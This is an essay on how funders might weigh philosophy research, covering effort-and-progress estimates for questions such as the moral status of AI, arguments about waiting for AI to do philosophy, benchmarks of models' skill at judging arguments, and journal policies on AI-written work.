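Applying the calculation to real questions requires knowing how much work philosophers have already done on each. The following figures are rough guesses.

- **Free will.** The roughly 9,500 English-language philosophers in permanent posts do about 3,200 philosopher-years of research a year. If 2% of that goes to free will, the question gets about 60. Philosophers have argued about it for more than two thousand years, but for most of that time there were very few of them. The total may be only about 70 years' work at today's rate, or 4,200 philosopher-years.
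- **Population ethics.** This subject deals with how to compare populations of different sizes, and it grew out of work by Derek Parfit and others in the 1970s and 1980s. The joint statement on the repugnant conclusion had 29 signatories, so the number of specialists is probably several dozen. If they spend 10 philosopher-years a year on it between them, the total so far might be 200.
- **The moral status of AI.** Philosophers wrote about this decades ago, but most of the work is recent. Suppose they now spend 15 philosopher-years a year on it and have spent 45 in total.

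| | Free will | Population ethics | Moral status of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort so far, in years at today's rate | 70 | 20 | 3 |
| Progress in ten years at today's rate | 0.19 | 0.58 | 2.12 |
| Progress if effort doubles at once | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.94 |
| Cost of doubling for ten years | $90 million | $15 million | $22.5 million |
| Gain per $10 million | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

On these guesses, a dollar spent on the moral status of AI produces nearly twenty times as much progress as a dollar spent on free will. If the work already done on the moral status of AI amounts to 150 philosopher-years instead of 45, the dollar still produces about fourteen times as much. Population ethics is a much older question, but a dollar spent on it produces almost as much progress as one spent on the moral status of AI, because so few people have worked on it. A funder should therefore look at the total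 work done on a question rather than its age.

Moving philosophers between topics works almost as well as adding new ones. If 15 of the 60 philosopher-years spent on free will each year went to the moral status of AI instead, and everyone who moved spent the first year reading, work on free will would lose less than 0.05 of a doubling over the decade, while work on the moral status of AI would gain 0.76. The difficulty is finding free will specialists who are willing to switch.

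The advantage shrinks if the young subject would have grown anyway, and the rise in job advertisements that mention AI makes that likely. If work on the moral status of AI grows by 20% a year without help, philosophers will do as much of it in the next decade as they would in 26 years at today's rate. An extra 15 philosopher-years a year would then add 0.43 of a doubling instead of 0.82. In that case a funder should spend early, while the extra work is still a large part of the total.

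A more basic objection is that this question is partly an old one. Whether an AI system matters morally may depend on whether it is conscious, and philosophers have worked on consciousness for a very long time. Joining that debate is more like joining the one about free will. Money would still go to a young question if it funded the newer, narrower parts, such as what would count as evidence of suffering in a system trained on human writing, or how companies should act while they are unsure.

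### Which assumptions could reverse the result?

Several changes to the assumptions make the gains smaller. The following table returns to the two questions with 100 and five years of work behind them:

| Assumption | Gain on the old question | Gain on the young question |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| New people contribute after six years | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Duplication: twice the people do 41% more useful work | 0.05 | 0.35 |
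| Both duplication and the six-year wait | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Five-year horizon | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Five-year horizon and a six-year wait | 0 | 0 |
| Young question yields nothing before 25 years' work | 0.13 | 0 |

Duplication at the level in the table reduces useful work about as much as the training delay does. Assuming no duplication on the old question, it would gain more from doubling only if doubling the people on the young question added less than 14% to useful work there. Something like this could happen if everyone new to the moral status of AI wrote the same introductory paper, but that is unlikely to continue for ten years.

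A shorter horizon has more effect on how a funder should hire than on which question to choose. By the start of 2030, in line with Patel's forecast, an immediate doubling would add 0.46 of a doubling to the young question, while people who began their training now would add nothing. They might even slow the work down, because someone would have to teach them. By the start of 2040, in line with Erdil's forecast, people trained from scratch would add 0.47 of a doubling. Even if ten years are available, the five-year figures may be the right ones, because an idea that takes five years to be noticed has to exist within the first five.

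Doubling the effort is less likely to produce an answer within ten years if the question may not have one. Suppose an old question and a young one are both unsolved, and each would take between 1 and 1,000 years' work at today's rate, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If both certainly have answers, doubling the effort raises the chance of solving the old one within ten years from 4% to 8%, and the young one from 21% to 30%. If each began with a 50% chance of having no answer, doubling raises the chance from 1% to 2% for the old question and from 9% to 13% for the young one. The old question's chances fall proportionally more because its longer record of failure is stronger evidence that it has no answer.

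But if only the young question carries that risk, its gain is about 4 percentage points, almost the same as the old question's, and a slightly higher risk would make the old question's gain the larger one. This comparison might suit a funder choosing between the moral status of AI, which may have no answer anyone can find, and a technical problem in logic that specialists are confident they can solve.

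A threshold can reverse the result. If the young question yields nothing until philosophers have done 20 years' work on it, an immediate doubling still reaches that threshold within the decade, but the gain falls to 0.32. If the threshold is above about 23 years, the gain is larger for the old question. Above 25, the extra work on the young question achieves nothing within the decade, although it brings a later answer closer.

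Cotton-Barratt points out that his simplest models always leave some chance of immediate success, even though people who know a problem well can often see that they are nowhere near solving it. A philosopher of mind might reasonably think we are nowhere near knowing whether AI systems are conscious, if that requires a good theory of human consciousness first.

A funder who wants results within ten years would then do better to pay for work that doesn't depend on the missing theory, such as evidence reviews like Jonathan Birch's on octopuses and crabs.

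## If AI can do philosophy, is it still worth funding people?

A funder could also wait for AI to produce the missing theory of consciousness, since it may soon be better at this than any philosopher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for waiting in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline".

### Questions that can wait

According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's guide to the book's last chapter, the argument runs roughly as follows:

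1. A discovery makes an answer available earlier. Its value is the difference between having the answer now and having it when somebody else would have found it.
2. For many questions in philosophy and mathematics, an earlier answer makes little difference.
3. Future people or machines will probably be better at answering them. Bostrom thinks even moderately enhanced human minds would outperform today's thinkers.
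4. Some questions, such as how to make AI safe, need answers before powerful AI arrives.

Bostrom quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't. He concludes that people should work on the urgent questions now and leave the others to their successors.

Suppose philosophers would settle a question in 2060, and extra funding would bring that forward to 2050. If AI would settle it in 2040 anyway, the funding wouldn't get us the answer any sooner. But if a government has to act on the answer in 2035, AI would also be too late.

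Some philosophical questions have deadlines of this kind. Bostrom recommends looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show that a whole plan is harmful instead of helpful, and much of that work is philosophical. One member of the reading group objected that the hardest questions in the book are about what is valuable, and would rather slow down all of science until philosophy catches up.

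The main reply to Bostrom is that people must also judge whether their successors reason well. If an AI system claimed to have solved ethics, somebody would have to decide whether to believe it, and asking the same system would not help. People therefore need to learn to recognize good philosophy before the successors arrive.

### Six fingers

Wei Dai fears that AI will master philosophy later than science and technology. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares this to early image generators, which could produce convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. The generators' training data contained few good pictures of hands and many blurred ones. Good philosophy is similarly scarce in language models' training data.

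Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, but their developers had advantages that philosophy lacks. Anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, anatomy is well understood, and more photographs are easy to take.

A commenter pointed out that "no good training data" could mean either that plenty of good philosophy exists and just needs to be separated from the rest, or that people can't reliably tell the difference. Dai was unsure which is true. Paying philosophers to sort arguments could help in the first case, but not in the second, because they would have no reliable standard to sort by.

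Another commenter doubted that philosophy needs special attention. The commenter argued that AI might learn philosophy from the existing literature and from people's ratings of its answers. If it didn't, people would notice and refuse to give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If the worry is that bad answers can look good, that also happens in economic policy, so researchers should work on the general problem.

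Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but philosophical mistakes could be permanent. For example, technology might let people lock in their present values, and many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. AI systems might also become so persuasive that people couldn't defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. Dai was uncertain about much of this, but thought the uncertainty meant the risk could be large.

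The comparison with mathematicians is the weakest part of the commenter's case. People notice bad mathematics because they can reliably check it.

### What a computer can check

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program like Lean check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A wrong proof fails however convincing it looks. Developers can use these programs to train AI, because they show at once whether an attempt succeeded. Matthew Braham, commenting in July 2026 on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), asked readers to imagine that AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped prove the hypothesis that November.

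A computer can check part of a philosophical argument too. Clay and Ontiveros give an example:

1. There could be a physical duplicate of me that isn't conscious.
2. If so, eliminative materialism (the view that mental states as we ordinarily understand them don't exist) is false.
3. So eliminative materialism is false.

A program can confirm that the conclusion follows, but it can't establish whether such a duplicate is possible, which is what philosophers disagree about. David Chalmers observed that an opponent can nearly always find a premise to deny.

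*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* starts from a more hopeful view. Williamson, a philosopher, regards both philosophy and mathematics as sciences, though not natural sciences. If he is right, AI's skill in other sciences might carry over to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and describes two ways to do it.

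One approach is an "escalating ladder". People can recognize philosophy that is better than they could write, so philosophers could grade AI systems on their reasoning rather than their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train a better system, which would grade the next one, and so on. But errors could accumulate. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on sound standards, the standards would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten generations.

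The other plan, from Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several AI systems to reason by different rules, for example giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which rules work best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then trust the systems that use those rules on philosophy. This could fail if a system that forecasts well starts from the wrong moral intuitions.

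### How well do models judge arguments?

Both plans depend on AI that can recognize a good argument. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can. They collected 951 critiques of arguments in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and other subjects, and rated each critique by hand. They compared how models and people ranked different critiques of the same argument, counting bad mistakes more heavily. The best model, GPT-5, had an error score of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

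One argument in the collection is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. A bad critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it is only about what someone believes. A good critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and explained at length why it was excellent.

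Newer and larger models generally did better, which suggests that some philosophical skill comes with general ability. But letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. That counts against Shulman's plan, though all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and developers have since released much stronger ones.

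The scores have other weaknesses. Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model does well largely by agreeing with one person. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, while AI-written ones were more often weak, so a model could also score well by recognizing the writing style.

Judging research plans is a similar problem, because nobody knows for years which plan was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give about 50%, and 92 pairs are too few to measure a ten-point difference precisely. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

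Other tests are only starting to appear. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that covers both understanding theories of law and applying them to cases. Bentham's Bulldog's impression is that models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but less well than doctoral students.

### What philosophers already do with AI

Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he warns that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms it allows.

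The best-known case is an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in August 2026, knowing that Claude had written most of it. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to a heavy-handed supervisor's. The article shows that AI can draft most of a paper that a leading journal will publish, but not that it could have done so without an expert. The editor also wanted to start a debate (Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*), so publication wasn't a blind test of quality. Later that month the journal banned AI-authored work (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*).

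Clay and Ontiveros think AI will contribute more as a set of tools, and compare its potential effect on philosophy to that of writing. They describe six kinds:

- **Recommendation** tools find relevant papers and objections while a philosopher is writing.
- **Synthesis** tools summarize the literature and keep encyclopedias up to date.
- **Systematizing** tools show which claims support or conflict with which others, across the whole subject.
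- **Simulation** tools argue as a particular philosopher, or a believer in a particular theory, would.
- **Formalizing** tools translate ordinary sentences into logic.
- **Reasoning** tools work out what follows from hundreds or thousands of claims at once.

They argue that these tools would help philosophers notice alternatives, find mistakes, think of new ideas and questions, and defend their conclusions. Philosophers who do these things better are more likely to reach true views, or at least get closer to them. Some of these tools now exist. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (February 2026) introduced one that two philosophers had built to write literature reviews.

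People would still have to check the relationships a tool finds between claims. Clay and Ontiveros imagine a reasoning tool that works like a journal. Philosophers would submit sets of claims and rules of inference, reviewers would reject those that were too far from sound, and the tool would combine the rest. This could help with the problem Lewis Ross describes, that philosophers don't build on one another's results. But the reviewers would have to agree on which premises to let in, and if they accepted only their own school's premises, the result would be another research programme.

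Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that philosophy is closer to literature than to science. On this view, philosophy will never produce a body of agreed truths, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of the problems each theory faces. Finding these problems means trying many objections against many versions of a theory, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to be very good at it. If Kaufman is right, AI is no reason to stop funding people, but funders shouldn't expect those people to produce answers.

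### Cheap papers, few readers

AI can already write a superficially plausible philosophy paper from a single instruction, as the philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *New* (Weinberg, 2026), an announcement of a conference and book series on the philosophy of AI. But reading such a paper carefully still takes just as long as before.

The sciences have the same problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Philosophers test ideas mainly by reading and arguing, so AI gives them more of both to do when they were already short of time for them.

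arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, began limiting each person to two submissions a month on 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152. According to the CERN Courier, arXiv also suspends people who post unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist.

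*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some philosophy journals and that some referees have used AI to write their reports. *Mind* and the *Philosophical Review* already limit authors to one submission a year. Refereeing takes perhaps 5% of philosophers' research time. If submissions rose tenfold and editors sent out the same share for review, refereeing would take half.

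Editors could use AI to read the extra papers, but the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* forbids it. Its policy says referees must never use AI to formulate a report or show an AI any part of a manuscript (BJPS 2026). The policy describes philosophy as something people do for other people, to understand and not just to produce truths. The editors expect to revise the policy as AI and opinions change, but for now they would rather be too strict than too lenient.

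The journal *Ethics* asks authors to disclose which AI tools they used and how, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. But authors have little reason to be honest if editors then think less of the paper. Loi (2025) discusses this conflict in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*. A commenter on Daily Nous cited a study of 75,000 papers from various fields in which only 76 disclosed any help from AI. Detection is unreliable too. When Braham's colleagues tried to tell human from AI writing in short hotel reviews, they were right between 53% and 66% of the time, though longer and more specialized texts are probably easier to classify.

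Eric Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written papers even when the arguments might be good. Readers can't check everything, so they rely on clues about what deserves their time, and one clue is that an expert chose every word. Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that the author's identity adds little. That is true only while referees can keep up with submissions. Another commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage would make sense with enough work, but could no longer assume this when reading Claude's writing.

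### Three cases for a funder

The amount that extra people can add depends on whether AI does good philosophy and whether anyone can tell if it does. The ten-year calculation gives a rough idea of this amount for a young question with five years' work behind it, at today's rate, assuming that AI starts to contribute after another five years.

| | Total work after ten years | With twice as many people | Gain, in doublings |
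|---|---|---|---|
| No contribution from AI | 15 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Good and recognized as good | 115 | 125 | 0.12 |
| Good but not trusted | 60 | 115 | 0.94 |
| Persuasive and poor | 12.5 | 20 | 0.68 |

The assumptions here are invented. If AI does good philosophy and people recognize that it's good, AI does 20 times as much work each year as today's philosophers, who carry on as before. If nobody trusts it, philosophers give up their own research to check AI's work, which takes a tenth as long as doing the work themselves. If AI's work is persuasive but poor, they lose half their time to reading and refuting it.

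**If AI philosophy is good and people recognize it**, as Bostrom's argument requires, extra philosophers add little by the tenth year. But doubling their number still gains 0.58 of a doubling by the end of the fifth year, before AI has contributed anything. A funder should therefore pay for work that someone will use in those first five years. It should not endow chairs to get answers, since most of their output would come after AI had overtaken them. People would still need to choose the questions and understand the results.

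**AI philosophy is good, but people don't trust it.** Each philosopher is now more useful, because an hour of checking makes ten hours of AI's work usable. Money should go to referees, shared standards and teams that include rival schools, so that others have a reason to accept their verdicts. The many trained philosophers without permanent jobs could start this work quickly. But if philosophers insist on checking every argument for themselves, as Ross says they do, much of the gain is lost.

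**If AI philosophy is persuasive but poor**, the table understates the harm, because it includes wasted time but not the false conclusions that people accept and act on. A funder who measured progress by counting papers would wrongly conclude that the field was advancing quickly. It would be best to fund people who look for errors in influential AI arguments, journals that readers can still trust, and research on how to tell good philosophy from bad.

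A funder can't yet tell which case is coming, and good AI philosophy may look much like AI philosophy that is merely persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog would take agreement between different AI systems as a sign that they had found the truth, but systems that learned from the same texts could share the same mistakes.

Better tests would be useful in all three cases, and they are cheap. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short critique, so their 1,458 ratings probably took between 120 and 365 hours. Ten times as many would take at most about two years of one philosopher's time and cost about $300,000. Longer texts would add to that, and someone would have to find or write the critiques. Funders could hide known errors in good arguments and measure how often AI systems find them, and how often philosophers miss them after reading an AI system's confident review.
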